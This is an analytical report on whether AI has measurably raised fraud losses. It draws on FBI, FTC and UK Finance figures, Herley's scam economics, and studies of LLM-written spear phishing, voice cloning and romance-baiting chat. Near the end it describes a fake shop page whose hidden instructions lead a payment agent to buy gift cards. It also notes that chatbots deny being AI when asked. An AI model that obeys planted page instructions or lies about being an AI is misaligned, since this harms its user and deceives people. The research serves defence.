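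The AI count comes from a tag that the FBI adds to complaints for tracking. A complaint gets the tag if the information in it "contains a reference to artificial intelligence", even if nobody has shown that the criminal used AI.

| Crime type, 2025 | All losses | Losses tagged AI | AI share of losses | AI share of complaints |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Investment | $8,649m | $632.0m | 7.3% | 6.0% |
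| Employment | $363m | $12.6m | 3.5% | 2.8% |
| Romance | $929m | $19.0m | 2.0% | 2.7% |
| Business email compromise | $3,047m | $30.3m | 1.0% | 0.5% |
| Tech support | $2,135m | $19.5m | 0.9% | 1.2% |
| Government impersonation | $798m | $7.1m | 0.9% | 0.8% |

Investment scams make up 71% of the tagged losses, perhaps partly because AI is often the product on offer. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) has sued companies that falsely promised customers higher earnings from AI tools. Someone who loses $50,000 to a fake "AI trading bot" will naturally mention AI in the complaint, even if a person wrote every message. In business email compromise, criminals pose as a boss or supplier, and a chatbot can easily write their emails. Yet only 135 of 24,768 complaints about this fraud mentioned AI.

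The FBI's figures also have gaps. The tag is available only once a complaint has a crime type, but the tables of AI complaints by crime type cover only 13,496 complaints, about 60% of the total, and 89% of the losses. The report also gives two figures for tagged losses that involved cryptocurrency, $659 million in one table and $742 million in another, without explaining the difference.

### What a mention of AI is worth

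Victims often can't tell how a criminal wrote a message, and many don't even know they are being defrauded. In 2025 the FBI contacted 3,780 people it had identified as victims of cryptocurrency investment scams, and 78% of them had not realised they were being scammed.

Readers have drawn firmer conclusions from the tag than it allows. iTnews' *AI-assisted fraud makes big debut in FBI's cybercrime stats* describes the $632 million of tagged investment losses as confirmed AI-assisted fraud. SecureWorld's *FBI* (2026) calls the $893 million a floor. The FBI argues that the gap between $632 million and more than $8 billion of investment losses demonstrates that many victims don't realise how far AI was involved, but the gap would be the same if criminals had used no AI in the other cases.

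The true figure could be higher or lower than the tagged one. Suppose half of the tagged investment losses involved AI only as a sales pitch, which leaves $316 million. If criminals also used AI in 2% of the untagged investment losses, the total would be about $480 million, and if they used it in 20%, the total would be $1.9 billion. No official source measures either share.

Victims' awareness of AI probably affects the count too. People aged 60 and over mentioned AI in 1.6% of their complaints, compared with 2.4% for everyone else. Criminals may use AI less on older people, or older people may be less likely to suspect it.

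Even a perfect count of the money lost to frauds involving AI would overstate the damage AI caused, because a gang that uses a chatbot to tidy up its English would have stolen some of the money anyway. In other cases, loss figures understate the harm. The FBI describes applicants who seem to use fake voices in online job interviews, and says they generally aim to get into a company's network, so the reported losses are small.

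### Losses were already rising

The FBI and FTC series both start well before ChatGPT's release in November 2022. The FTC column uses rounded figures from the agency's *The Rising Scam Economy* (2026). The column's 2020 value is calculated from the "nearly 430%" rise that the FTC reports between 2020 and 2025.

| Year | FBI losses | Change | FTC losses |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2020 | $4.2bn | – | about $3bn |
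| 2021 | $6.9bn | +64% | over $6bn |
| 2022 | $10.3bn | +49% | nearly $9bn |
| 2023 | $12.5bn | +21% | over $10bn |
| 2024 | $16.6bn | +33% | over $12bn |
| 2025 | $20.9bn | +26% | $15.9bn |

Losses reported to the FBI grew by about 57% a year from 2020 to 2022 and by about 27% a year from 2022 to 2025. In dollars, the average increases were closer, at $3.1 billion and $3.5 billion a year. Neither comparison shows a clear break when generative AI became widely available.

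Much of the earlier growth came from cryptocurrency, which lets a victim send a large sum abroad in minutes with no bank able to recall it. Crypto investment scams cost victims $7.2 billion in 2025. The FBI says organised criminals in Southeast Asia run most of them, using trafficked people as forced labour. But crypto accounted for only about half of the total increase in losses in 2025. Losses involving cryptocurrency rose by 22%, while other losses rose by about 30%.

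Larger losses per victim explain more of the growth than extra victims do. Complaints to the FBI rose by 27% between 2020 and 2025, while the average loss rose from about $5,300 to $20,699. The FTC also attributes the growth in its figures largely to more people reporting losses of $100,000 or more. If AI mainly helped criminals send more messages, we would expect many more complaints rather than much larger losses. The pattern would fit better if AI helped criminals keep up long deceptions, but scam compounds were already doing that before 2023.

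The AI tag also gives a rough test of whether AI explains the growth in losses. Even if none of the tagged losses would have happened without AI, removing them from the 2025 total still leaves a rise of 20% on 2024. AI could explain that rise only through frauds in which the victim did not mention AI.

### Can the American series be trusted on growth?

The FBI's complaint centre is one of nearly 180 sources that feed the FTC's database, so a jump in complaints to the FBI can raise both the FBI and FTC series.

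The FTC's sources also change. The agency added 70 in 2025, including transport and toll authorities, according to its *Consumer Sentinel Network News* (2026). Reports of government impersonation rose by 40% that year, which Hays Post's *FTC* (2026) attributes partly to fake texts about unpaid road tolls. Some of the increase may come from toll authorities passing on complaints that the FTC had not received before. Any rise in 2026 will need the same caution, because the FTC has since added Visa, HSBC's American bank and the regulator of American stockbrokers.

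Reported losses can also rise sharply when slightly more victims report fraud. The FTC cites research in which only 4.8% of the victims of mass-market fraud complained to a government body or a Better Business Bureau. If that share rose to 6%, reported losses would grow by 25% without any more fraud, which is about as much as they grew in 2025 (FTC, 2026).

The FTC's figure for losses to government impersonation rose by 17% in 2025, to $920 million, while the FBI's rose by 97%, to $798 million. An effect of AI would have to be very large to stand out from differences like this. No single body reconciles the figures. At least 13 federal agencies work on scams, largely independently of one another, according to *Government-wide Strategy Expeditiously Needed to Counter Scams* (Bagdoyan, 2026), testimony from Congress's audit office.

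### Test one: did labour-intensive scams grow faster?

A romance scammer may spend months chatting to one victim, whereas a fake seller can post one listing and wait for buyers. If AI now handles part of these conversations, scams that take a lot of human work should have grown faster than those that take little. The FBI publishes comparable figures by crime type for 2023 to 2025, which allow a rough test.

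| Scam | Work per victim | Losses 2023 | Losses 2025 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Employment | Days or weeks of chat | $70m | $363m | +417% |
| Tech support | Live phone calls | $925m | $2,135m | +131% |
| Government impersonation | Live phone calls | $394m | $798m | +102% |
| Investment | Weeks or months of chat | $4,570m | $8,649m | +89% |
| Romance | Weeks or months of chat | $653m | $929m | +42% |
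| Business email compromise | Research and a few emails | $2,947m | $3,047m | +3% |
| Lottery and inheritance | Mostly a standard script | $95m | $194m | +105% |
| Undelivered goods or payment | One listing | $310m | $503m | +63% |
| Advance fee | Mostly a standard script | $135m | $156m | +16% |

Total losses rose by 67% over the same two years. Losses grew faster than that for four of the five scams that rely most on conversation, which is consistent with AI helping scammers. Romance scam losses did not, although those scams depend on conversation the most. British romance scam losses also rose by only about 7% between 2023 and 2025. Losses from business email compromise barely changed, and fell after inflation, even though the scam relies on convincing written English.

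Scam compounds and large call centres could also explain the growth, since they too make labour cheaper and they specialise in the scams that grew. Employment scams started growing early, and the FTC recorded losses to job scams rising from $90 million in 2020 to $501 million in 2024.

Phishing is missing from the table because its figures are not comparable over time. Complaints from people over 60 rose from 2,856 to 48,064 in two years, while total complaints fell by 36%. The mix of people who receive phishing messages could hardly have changed that much in two years, so a change in how people report phishing, or in how the FBI classifies it, is more likely. The rise in losses from $19 million to $216 million is therefore weak evidence that criminals got much better at phishing.

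### Test two: did fraud spread to new languages?

Scammers who write only English once struggled to deceive people in Hungary or Finland. Chatbots write fluently in many languages, so losses should have grown faster outside the English-speaking world. The best test would compare losses by victims' language before and after 2023, but no official series groups losses by language.

Comparing Britain with the EU is a crude way to test whether AI has helped fraudsters overcome language barriers. British losses to authorised fraud rose by 5% in 2024, while EU losses on transfers where a criminal manipulated the payer rose by about 41%, as one would expect if AI had helped.

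Other changes could have caused the same gap. Many European customers were switching to instant transfers, and banks were still deciding which frauds to count as manipulation. British banks had been refunding many victims and checking payees' names for years. The comparison is also between one country and a large group in which most people speak widely used languages such as German, French or Italian. Breaking down the figures by country would help test the language explanation. If it is right, the effect should be stronger for Finnish and Hungarian victims than for French ones.

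### Test three: attempts against successes

The share of fraud attempts that succeed should fall if AI mainly helps criminals make more attempts, and rise if it makes each attempt more convincing.

Britain has the best data for unauthorised fraud. In the first half of 2025 banks blocked £870 million, according to UK Finance, and lost £372 million, according to PYMNTS's *Authorized Push Payment Fraud Losses in UK Rise 12%* (2025). So criminals tried to steal about £1.24 billion and got 30% of it. A year later banks blocked £810.5 million and lost £343.5 million, according to Business Quarter, so criminals tried to steal £1.15 billion and again got 30%. UK Finance reports that losses fell by 2%, which implies that it has since revised the 2025 figure down to about £351 million. That would lower the earlier share to 29%. With either figure, the value of attempted fraud fell by 5–7% and the share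 stolen hardly changed.

The number of successful unauthorised frauds also fell by 17%, to 1.64 million. *UK Fraud Cases Hit Record High* (Muncaster, 2026) instead reports a rise in cases recorded by Cifas, a British body through which companies share fraud records. Its members filed over 220,000 cases in the first half of 2026, a record for the period, mainly because of identity fraud and account takeovers. Cifas covers other industries as well as banks, which may explain the difference.

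AI should matter most in authorised fraud. British banks recorded 138,345 cases of it in the first half of 2026, up 25%. The average loss was about £2,280, slightly less than a year earlier, so the increase in losses came entirely from more cases. About 69% of the cases were purchase scams, which need an advert but little conversation.

Part of the rise was a rebound, because cases had fallen by 8% in the first half of 2025. Compared with the first half of 2024, they were up by about 15%, or 7% a year. The success rate can't be calculated without figures for blocked authorised fraud. If BioCatch's 62% rise in scam attempts in 2025 could be compared with the 7% annual rise in successful cases, the success rate would have fallen by about a third. That would suggest that banks were stopping most of the extra attempts.

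Reports of government impersonation to the FTC in America show the same pattern. They rose by 40% and losses by 17%, so the average loss per report fell by about a sixth. But criminals can send mass messages cheaply without AI. In November 2025 Google sued a group behind Lighthouse, a ready-made kit that criminals can rent to send fraudulent texts and collect victims' details.

### Percentages without denominators

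Companies that sell fraud detection publish much larger increases than the official series do. Onfido, which sells identity checks, reported a rise of about 3,000% in deepfake attempts in 2023. A 3,000% rise means 31 times as many, so a company that found 10 deepfakes in a million identity checks one year would find 310 in a million the next, which is still only 0.03% of checks.

Such a figure can also rise without any change in what criminals do, if the company signs up more customers, improves its detector, or starts counting simple face swaps as deepfakes. A count of attempts doesn't measure money lost, since the company caught the fakes it counted. Before using a vendor's percentage, an analyst should look for the number of cases in the first year, the total number of checks in both years, and the vendor's definition of a deepfake. If the vendor, which sells protection against deepfakes,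 doesn't publish these, the percentage shows only that the technique exists.

Campaigners' estimates have other weaknesses. The figure of $6.3 billion a year for American AI fraud appears to come from the Consumer Federation of America's *The Scam Economy* (2026). It equals the FBI's $893 million multiplied by about 7.1, the factor the report uses to allow for victims who never complain. That factor may be reasonable for fraud in general, but here it also multiplies the losses from complaints in which AI was only the sales pitch.

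Some claims present total fraud losses as losses to AI fraud. Sputnik's *英媒：英国民众2026上半年因不法人士利用AI诈骗损失约6.6亿英镑* (2026), a Chinese-language story from a Russian state outlet, says fraudsters using AI took about £660 million from the British public in the first half of 2026. That is the total for all British payment fraud, including stolen cards. UK Finance sorts those losses by type of scam and by where the scam began, not by whether a criminal used AI.

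Other commentators treat the rise in losses itself as evidence that AI caused it. An industry comment that UK Finance (2026) published with its annual figures calls them a measure of "the technological advantage fraudsters currently enjoy", and names AI. Which? also blames AI for the growth of authorised fraud in 2025, though it notes that fraud grew particularly sharply on transfers outside the refund rules. More convincing scams should raise losses on every kind of transfer, so that pattern fits better with fraudsters shifting to transfers the rules don't cover.

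### The case for a visible effect, and the case against

The best argument that AI has visibly affected losses begins with deception, the kind of fraud AI should help criminals with most. In Britain and the EU, losses to deception have risen while losses to other bank-transfer frauds have fallen. Growth in American losses slowed to 21% in 2023 and then picked up, at about the time criminals would have learned to use the new tools. British authorised fraud rose by 19% in 2025 and 22% in the first half of 2026, even though banks had more reason than ever to prevent it. Thousands of American victims also say that AI played some part.

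Other evidence suggests that AI is not the main cause of rising losses. Deception was already replacing technical theft before 2023, and American losses grew faster in 2021 and 2022 than in any year since. Business email compromise is an obvious use for a chatbot, but losses from it have been flat. Crypto payments, forced labour, kits for sending scam texts and gaps in the refund rules explain much of the growth. Even if AI caused every loss the FBI tagged as AI-related, it would account for about a twentieth of the total.

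The case against an AI effect is stronger for the American figures up to 2025 than for the British figures for 2026. In Britain, the number of cases rose along with the losses, and late-reported investment scams cannot explain a surge made up mostly of small purchases. But the British figures cover only one half-year, and the half-year they are compared with was unusually low.

Loss figures would also not show a considerable gain for criminals if banks' machine-learning software cancelled out most of it, and a moderate effect would be easy to miss. If AI had added $1 billion to American losses in 2025, it would have raised that year's growth rate by 6 percentage points, half the 12-point increase between 2023 and 2024.

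## Deciding what carries over to AI-driven deception

The loss figures do not yet show how much AI has helped fraudsters, so a forecast has to draw on what happened when earlier technologies arrived. One argument from that history runs as follows:

1. Technical checks beat the copying of credentials such as card data and passwords.
2. Criminals then turned to deceiving people.
3. AI makes deception cheaper.
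4. So AI will help attackers most where defence has been weakest.

Technical checks stopped most card counterfeiting, but only where they covered nearly all payments. Counterfeit losses on British cards fell by 97% from their peak, while the counterfeit rate on American debit cards, which shops could still swipe, fell by about a sixth. It also helped that a chip's code is either right or wrong. Banks have no similar test for whether a fund manager is telling the truth.

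Fraud shifted towards deception, but not every kind of deception grew. British losses to redirection scams halved between 2021 and 2025, even though chatbots were spreading and impersonating a bank or a boss is an obvious use for AI. Losses to fake sellers, fake funds and similar scams rose by nearly half over the same years. Making deception easier is therefore not enough to raise losses when the victim or the bank has something specific to check.

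The conclusion also leaves out the last step of the crime, getting the money out. A victim's money still has to pass through banks, card networks or cryptocurrency exchanges, where defenders can stop it, and defenders have AI too. How much AI helps a scammer depends on whether talking to victims or getting the money out was harder.

### What limited scams before AI

Emails promising a share of a Nigerian fortune are famously hard to believe. Herley (2012), in *Why do Nigerian Scammers Say They are from Nigeria?*, checked a website that collects scam emails and found that 51% named Nigeria as the source of the money and 34% named another West African country. Since the scammers are lying anyway, they could easily claim to be in Switzerland instead.

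Herley's explanation is that the emails cost almost nothing to send, but each reply starts a long correspondence, which wastes the scammer's time if the person becomes suspicious halfway through. An absurd story puts off almost everyone except the people most likely to pay.

Herley calls a target "viable" if the scammer would end up with their money. The expected profit from a population of N people is:

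profit = (d × tp × G − (1 − d) × fp × C) × N

Let d be the share of people who are viable, G the net gain from each of them, and C the cost of a failed conversation. The scammer talks to a share tp of the viable people and a share fp of the others, and a stricter filter lowers both shares. Talking to everyone pays only if d is greater than C / (G + C). For example, if a success brings in nine times what a failure costs, more than one person in ten has to be viable. Otherwise the scammer has to filter, and profits from loosening the filter only as long as the extra victims bring in more than the extra failed conversations cost.

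Scam gangs still filter this way. For *Love, Lies, and Language Models*, Gressel, Pankajakshan and colleagues (2025) interviewed 145 insiders from "romance-baiting" operations, which use weeks of friendly or romantic chat to lead victims into fake cryptocurrency investments. Most were trafficking survivors who had been forced to do the chatting. One described having to find out a target's job, city, hobbies and investment experience in the first few conversations, before the team decided whether to continue.

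Murphy and Stone make the same argument about hacking, concluding that a shortage of skilled people limited the number of attacks because there were always more vulnerable companies than attackers could reach. Dickinson (2024), in *The Patterns of Digital Deception*, argues that digital scams are more efficient than older ones but no better at deceiving people. A con artist once had to spend hours finding a victim and learning their weaknesses, while targeted advertising does this at almost no cost.

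A blogger at flyingpenguin objects that Herley is wrong about who the victims are, since they include bankers and a former intelligence agent who were used to judging risks but fell for an appeal to a particular bias. Herley's arithmetic doesn't depend on gullibility, only on some sign of who will pay. But the objection matters for AI because, if scammers can relax their filters when AI lowers the cost of talking to targets, they will reach people who would have deleted the Nigerian email and who consider themselves hard to fool.

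### A worked example of cheaper conversation

Suppose a scammer can reach 100,000 people, of whom 1,000 are viable, and gains $990 from each success. A failed conversation costs $110 with a human worker and $10 with an AI. The scammer's filter ranks a viable person above a non-viable one 90% of the time. Herley's curve for a filter of this quality gives the most profitable choice in each case.

| | Human conversation | AI conversation |
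|---|---|---|
| Cost of a failed conversation | $110 | $10 |
| Viable people contacted | 340 of 1,000 | 818 of 1,000 |
| Other people contacted | about 1,290 of 99,000 | about 18,000 of 99,000 |
| Profit | about $195,000 | about $630,000 |

In this example, the AI is no more persuasive than the human worker, yet the number of victims rises 2.4 times and profit more than triples. The scammer's total spending on failed conversations also rises, because there are 14 times as many of them. Most of the new victims were always vulnerable but were too hard to identify among everyone else.

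Cheaper conversation also makes scamming less risky for a small gang. Herley gives the example of an attack that costs $20 and succeeds once in a thousand attempts. A gang with $10,000 can afford 500 attempts and has a 60% chance of running out of money before its first victim. At 20 cents an attempt, the same budget buys 50,000 attempts, and the gang is almost certain to find a victim.

The example leaves out the cost of moving the money. Suppose banks made moving it hard enough to halve the gain from each victim, to $495. On the same curve, the scammer with an AI would still contact about 700 of the viable people, but profit would fall by about 60%, to roughly $250,000. A defence at the payment stage can therefore remove most of the profit while most of the victims are still scammed, unless it makes the scam not worth running at all.

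### Experiments on emails, voices and long conversations

Heiding, Lermen and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Large Language Models' Ability to Automate Spear Phishing*, compared emails written by people with emails written by language models, the technology behind chatbots. Spear phishing is phishing tailored to one person. The researchers divided 101 participants into four groups and recorded how many in each clicked a link. Among those sent generic scam emails, 12% clicked, compared with 54% for emails written by human experts, 54% for fully automated emails and 56% for automated emails that a person had helped with.

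With about 25 people in each group, each person accounts for about four percentage points, so the experiment is too small to distinguish the last three results from one another. It does show that tailored messages beat generic ones by a wide margin and that a machine can do the tailoring. The automated research on each target was accurate in 88% of cases.

Czybik, Kouam and colleagues (2026) ran a much larger test in *A Large-Scale Study of Personalized Phishing using Large Language Models*. Their software started with only an email address, searched the web for information about its owner and wrote a message based on what it found. The targets were 7,741 employees of TU Braunschweig, a German university, according to Fame Systems' *AI Spear Phishing Tested* (2026). Phishing Tackle, a company that sells phishing training, reports that the personalised messages got nearly three times as many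 clicks as generic ones and cost about three US cents each.

At that price, emailing the entire staff would cost about $230. If generic emails got 4 clicks per hundred sent and tailored ones got 12, each extra click would cost less than 40 cents. Attackers used to save tailored messages for finance directors and system administrators, but at these prices they no longer have a reason to.

Neither experiment measured stolen money. A click may only open a fake login page, where the thief still needs the victim's passcode, and the bank may then block the payment. These obstacles could explain why American losses to business email compromise have barely grown, even though AI can now write the emails as well as experts can. These criminals may also have been writing good emails already.

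The evidence on voices comes from smaller tests. In *Can You Tell It's AI?* (2026), 22 people listened to the openings of scam calls and did worse than chance at guessing whether each voice was human or synthetic. The test used only eight clips of each kind, each 10 to 15 seconds long, and the synthetic voices came from an ordinary commercial text-to-speech service. *The Age of Sensorial Zero Trust* (2025) summarises an experiment in which listeners mistook a cloned voice for the real person's about 80% of the time.

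The two experiments are relevant to different scams. A synthetic voice that passes as human can replace a call-centre worker, which saves the criminal money but doesn't provide a better story. A cloned voice lets a criminal impersonate the victim's daughter, which few callers could do well with their own voices. Such calls remain a small part of the recorded losses, and unlike someone on a real call, a listener who hears a 15-second clip in a quiet room isn't panicking and can't ask questions.

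The best evidence for long conversations is an experiment by Gressel and colleagues. They told 22 people that they would chat with two partners for a week. One was a human operator and the other a language model that imitated the way people text. Participants trusted the model significantly more, and 46% complied with its requests, compared with 18% for the human. In a group of 22, that gap is only about six people. The human operators also weren't working under threat from a gang, so they may have been less persuasive than workers in a scam compound.

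The interviews show how much labour AI could replace. In one division of about 300 people in Myanmar, 87% of the staff found targets and gained their trust, and the remaining 13% took the money, laundered it and ran the operation. If AI did all the chatting, about 260 of the 300 jobs would disappear. The gang could then handle only as many victims as its senior staff had time to persuade to invest, until AI took over that work too. Insiders reported that gangs already use language models, for instance to translate messages.

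### Tests of AI on the defenders' side

Filters that read messages do badly on romance-baiting scams. Gressel and colleagues ran romance-baiting conversations through three widely used moderation tools, from Meta, Google and OpenAI, which detected none of them. The messages are friendly and supportive, and nothing in them is harmful until someone mentions an investment. The researchers also found that commercial chatbots would deny being AI when asked, so a suspicious victim can't rely on asking.

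Banks can't see the chat between a scammer and a customer, but they can see that the customer has just made a first payment to an account that opened last week and has received money from 30 strangers. British banks report how much fraud they stop without separating out AI's contribution, so there is no public trial to compare with the experiments on attackers' use of AI.

Another defence is to have AI talk to the scammers. Human "scambaiters" pretend to be victims to waste scammers' time. AI scambaiters can hold many of these conversations at once and try to obtain the details of mule accounts, which banks can then close. One system held more than 2,600 conversations with real scammers and obtained payment details in about 32% of those that developed far enough.

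Scammers will presumably use AI as well, to spot the fake victims. *The Promise of Strategic Agentic Scambaiting* (Satyam, Siadati and colleagues, 2026) models this contest. The scammer doesn't know whether each contact is a real victim or a baiting bot, and revises its estimate after every message. For example, a scammer who is 70% sure of having a real victim, and gets a reply that is twice as likely to come from a bot, should become 54% sure. The scammer can continue, probe or give up. It gains 100 points if a real victim pays and loses 5 for each exchange with a bot.

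When bots made up 30% of contacts, the simulated scammer gained about 53 points from the average real victim and lost 32 on the average bot, for an average profit of 28 points per conversation. Scamming became unprofitable when bots made up 55–60% of contacts, or 1.2 to 1.5 bots per real victim. That is a very large number of bots, but fewer would be needed if real victims paid less often in practice than in the model, where just over half did.

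Satyam and colleagues then let both sides improve at the same pace. The bots obtained account details in 37% of conversations, up from 23%, because a bot that talks exactly like a victim gives the scammer nothing to detect. The researchers describe this as an arms race that favours the defender. But the scammer's earnings also rose by about a quarter, because better bots kept conversations going and did little to protect the real victims. Identifying more mule accounts helps only if banks act on the information.

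The simulations of whole campaigns bear most directly on the effect of cheaper conversation. The scammer started with 50 mule accounts and lost one each time a bot obtained its details. Cutting the cost of conversation to an eighth raised the scammer's earnings per conversation by more than a third. But the scammer also stayed in conversations longer and lost mule accounts sooner, so the campaign ended after 543 conversations instead of 758. Multiplying earnings per conversation by the number of conversations gives almost the same total as before the cut. When the scammer instead contacted eight times as many people and the number of bots stayed the same, the total rose about sevenfold.

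In Herley's model, by contrast, cheaper conversation more than tripled profits. The results differ because Herley's scammer can always find somewhere to put the money, while the simulated one runs out of accounts. Satyam and colleagues built in that limit by not letting the scammer recruit new mules and by giving the defenders 1,000 email identities to use up. Real gangs do recruit, and a cryptocurrency wallet costs nothing to replace. This defence therefore looks more promising for bank transfers than for the crypto investment scams that cost Americans the most, except where a victim first has to send money from a bank to an exchange.

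### Does growing investment favour attack first and defence later?

Garfinkel and Dafoe (2019), in *How does the offense-defense balance scale?*, asked what happens when attackers and defenders both invest more. One of their examples is a program with N security holes. The attacker finds A of them at random and the defender finds and fixes D of them, also at random. The attacker can use only the holes that the defender missed:

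usable holes = A × (N − D) / N

If an attacker and a defender put equal effort into finding ten holes and each finds two, the attacker has 1.6 usable holes on average. If each finds five, the attacker has 2.5. If each finds eight, the number is back to 1.6, and if each finds all ten, it is zero. More investment by both sides helps the attacker at first because the defender misses most of the holes the attacker finds. It helps the defender later because the defender has found most of the holes.

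Garfinkel and Dafoe list four conditions that together are enough to produce this pattern. A full defence at any one point must stop the attack there, defenders must be able to cover every point, attackers must be able to profit from gaps before defenders close them all, and the overall attack must fail if it fails at every point. Fraud always meets the last condition because total losses are the sum of individual losses. The table shows whether three kinds of payment fraud meet the other three.

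| Condition | Copied cards | Break-ins to online accounts | Fake sellers and funds |
|---|---|---|---|
| A full defence works at each point | Yes, if the terminal refuses swipes | Mostly, unless the customer gives away a code | No, the customer wants to pay |
| Defenders can cover every point | Yes, the number of terminals is limited | Largely, each bank runs its own login | No, criminals can invent new stories |
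| Attackers profit from gaps | Yes, abroad and at cash machines | Yes | Yes |

Copied cards meet all the conditions, and British counterfeit losses rose and then collapsed, as the theory predicts. The American exception also fits, because shops there never stopped accepting swipes, so defenders never covered every point. Break-ins to online accounts also rose and fell in Britain and the Netherlands, then rose again when criminals began persuading customers to give up their codes. This evidence doesn't prove the theory, because nobody recorded what either side invested, and losses can rise and fall for other reasons.

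Scams with fake sellers and funds don't meet two of the conditions. They look more like Garfinkel and Dafoe's counter-example of a ship defending itself against missiles. If each interceptor has a 90% chance of hitting its target, then on average one missile hits the ship when there are ten missiles and ten interceptors, and ten do when there are a hundred of each. More investment on both sides keeps helping the attacker, unless the defender can launch far more interceptors than there are missiles.

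In the same way, if AI multiplied scam attempts by ten and defenders still stopped 90% of them, losses would rise tenfold. Defenders would have to stop 99% to keep losses level. Garfinkel and Dafoe left phishing and other deception for later work, so this extension of their argument is untested.

Defenders may do better to focus on the bank accounts that receive the money. Nobody can list all the stories a scammer might tell, but these accounts are limited in number, and banks decide who may open one. If banks could close mule accounts faster than gangs could recruit new mules, these scams might meet the conditions after all. Britain's rule that the receiving bank pays half of each refund gives banks a reason to close them.

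### Where the analogy breaks

Earlier payment defences took between 5 and 30 years to spread, but they still worked because the tools of fraud changed slowly. A skimmer from 2005 did much the same job in 2015. AI changes much faster. *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (Pilz, Heim and Brown, 2023) cites an estimate that the computing power needed to recognise images at a fixed level of accuracy halved every nine months between 2012 and 2022. At that pace, it falls about a hundredfold in five years, the shortest time any of the earlier defences took to spread. Language models may improve at a different rate, but a defence designed against today's scams could easily be out of date by the time most banks have it.

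Chip cards also had a single technical standard, which the card networks could write once and then push everyone to adopt. A scam may begin with an advert on a social network, move to a messaging app, continue by phone and end with payments from a bank to a crypto exchange. No standard covers all of these companies, and most of them lose nothing when the scam succeeds. But the scammer has to get past every one of them. Lohn's list of arguments about cyber conflict includes both that attackers need only one success and that they must penetrate all the defences. A scammer who contacts 100,000 people needs to fool only one of them, but any company along the way can stop the scam by blocking its step.

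Many capable AI models are open-weight, so anyone can download and run them. Card networks could make a copied magnetic stripe worthless by refusing to accept it, but nobody can recall a model after release. Pilz and colleagues note that the organisations with the most computing power still get new abilities first, which could give defenders a head start. That head start helps only while better models make better scams. Criminals have little need for the best model if a cheap one can already pass as a human friend for a week.

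Open models help banks too, because a bank can run the same model as the criminals, generate thousands of likely scam conversations, and use them to train its staff and software. Garfinkel and Dafoe found that software defenders gain when their tools tend to find the same vulnerabilities as the attackers' tools, and banks may gain in a similar way when scams come from the same few models.

The history of payment fraud has no close equivalent to AI agents that hold their users' payment access. A person may let an agent shop, book travel and pay bills with a saved card or a linked bank account. A criminal can then deceive the agent instead of the person, for instance with a fake shop whose web page contains hidden instructions to buy gift cards. The owner agreed to let the agent pay but never agreed to that payment, so it doesn't clearly count as either authorised or unauthorised fraud. Until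 the rules are clear, banks and customers will argue over who bears the loss, as they did over disputed PIN purchases.

Agents would also change Herley's calculation, because many people use copies of the same agent. A criminal could practise on one copy until a trick worked and then use it on all the others, without needing to filter for the most promising targets. But a developer can also correct a weakness in every copy within days, whereas teaching millions of people to recognise a scam takes years and never fully works. Banks can add their own limits, such as a list of approved payees or a daily maximum.

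Contactless cards are perhaps the nearest precedent, because banks approved small purchases without checking who was holding the card. Thieves exploited this, but spending limits kept contactless fraud to about 8% of British card losses in 2025.

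## Turning the record into a forecast of AI-enabled fraud losses

Some past forecasts of payment fraud can now be checked against actual losses. In 2002, Levi and Handley published the British card industry's estimate of £450 million for 2005. It was only 2% above the actual losses reported in Finextra's *UK phishing fraud losses double*.

A forecast should also beat simple alternatives. Assuming that losses stayed at their 2000 level would have given nearly £300 million for 2005, about a third too low. The industry forecast £800 million without chip and PIN, which implies growth of 22% a year from 2000. When the 2005 results came out, APACS (2006) called the fall in losses "cast-iron proof" that the new cards worked, but nobody can check what losses would have been without them.

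### Right total, wrong parts

Levi and Handley also gave enough detail to score the parts of the £450 million forecast. They put fraud on lost and stolen cards at £154 million, or £103 million with PINs, and thought counterfeiting might be more than twice as high. With the £154 million figure, those two types alone would come to over £460 million, so the £450 million total must assume PINs.

| Card fraud in 2005 | Forecast | Actual |
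|---|---|---|
| Lost or stolen | £103m | £89.0m |
| Counterfeit | about £206m | £96.8m |
| All other types | about £141m | £253.6m |
| Total | £450m | £439.4m |

The forecast was £123 million too high on the two older frauds and £113 million too low on everything else, so the errors nearly cancelled out.

Most of the shortfall was in card-not-present fraud, which the industry expected to fall steadily after 2003. The Register (2005) reports that losses instead rose by 24% in 2004, to £150.8 million, which implies about £122 million in 2003. They reached £183.2 million in 2005. The industry had counted on new checks of cardholders' addresses and card security codes to reduce this fraud. APACS credited the checks with slowing the growth, and losses fell as a share of remote spending between 2004 and 2006. The forecasters may have judged the checks correctly but underestimated how much people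 would buy online.

The total was also right for only one year. Losses were £504.8 million in 2004 and just over £600 million in 2008, so the same reasoning would have produced a poor forecast for either year.

### Twenty years on

Levi and Handley also speculated about the next twenty years, but warned that nobody could do so with confidence. The table compares their ideas with what happened by 2022, or by a later year where 2022 figures are unavailable.

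| Speculation in 2002 | What happened | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Online shopping could become a large source of card fraud | It caused £220.5m of losses in 2022, 40% of the total | Right |
| Digital goods could bring many small frauds | The average remote fraud fell from £300 in 2016 to £178 in 2022, partly because of passcodes | Right about size, unclear about cause |
| Skilled criminals might attack stronger security for bigger rewards | Criminals more often persuaded customers to give up their codes | Mostly wrong |
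| Biometric checks, once trusted, could become a target | Criminals use deepfakes to get past identity checks | Right |
| Cards for small purchases would bring their own problems if they caught on | Contactless fraud cost £46.8m in 2025 | Right |
| More young people might turn to card fraud | Loss figures don't record offenders' ages | Cannot be scored |

This record is weaker than it looks because most of the statements use "could" or "might", which makes them hard to get wrong, and none gives an amount. A bank that had used the list to plan its defences would have missed authorised fraud, which cost £485.2 million in 2022, nearly as much as all card fraud. Levi and Handley were writing only about cards, so the omission was more a limit of their subject than a mistake.

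### Deloitte's two American forecasts

The consultancy Deloitte forecast in May 2024 that generative AI could help push American fraud losses from about $12 billion in 2023 to $40 billion by 2027. That would require growth of about 34% a year. The 2023 figure is close to the $12.5 billion that victims reported to the FBI that year.

Victims reported $20.9 billion in losses to the FBI in 2025, compared with the roughly $22.4 billion that Deloitte's forecast implied for that year. Losses would now have to grow by 38% a year to reach the $40 billion Deloitte forecast for 2027. If they kept growing at the 2025 rate of 26%, they would reach about $33 billion. So the forecast looks too high, though not absurd.

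The $40 billion forecast is much less plausible for losses caused by AI than for total losses. Losses in complaints that mentioned AI came to $893 million in 2025 and would have to grow 45-fold in two years to reach $40 billion. Even if total losses reached that level, this would not show that AI was responsible, because total losses grew faster than 34% a year in 2021 and 2022, before criminals had chatbots.

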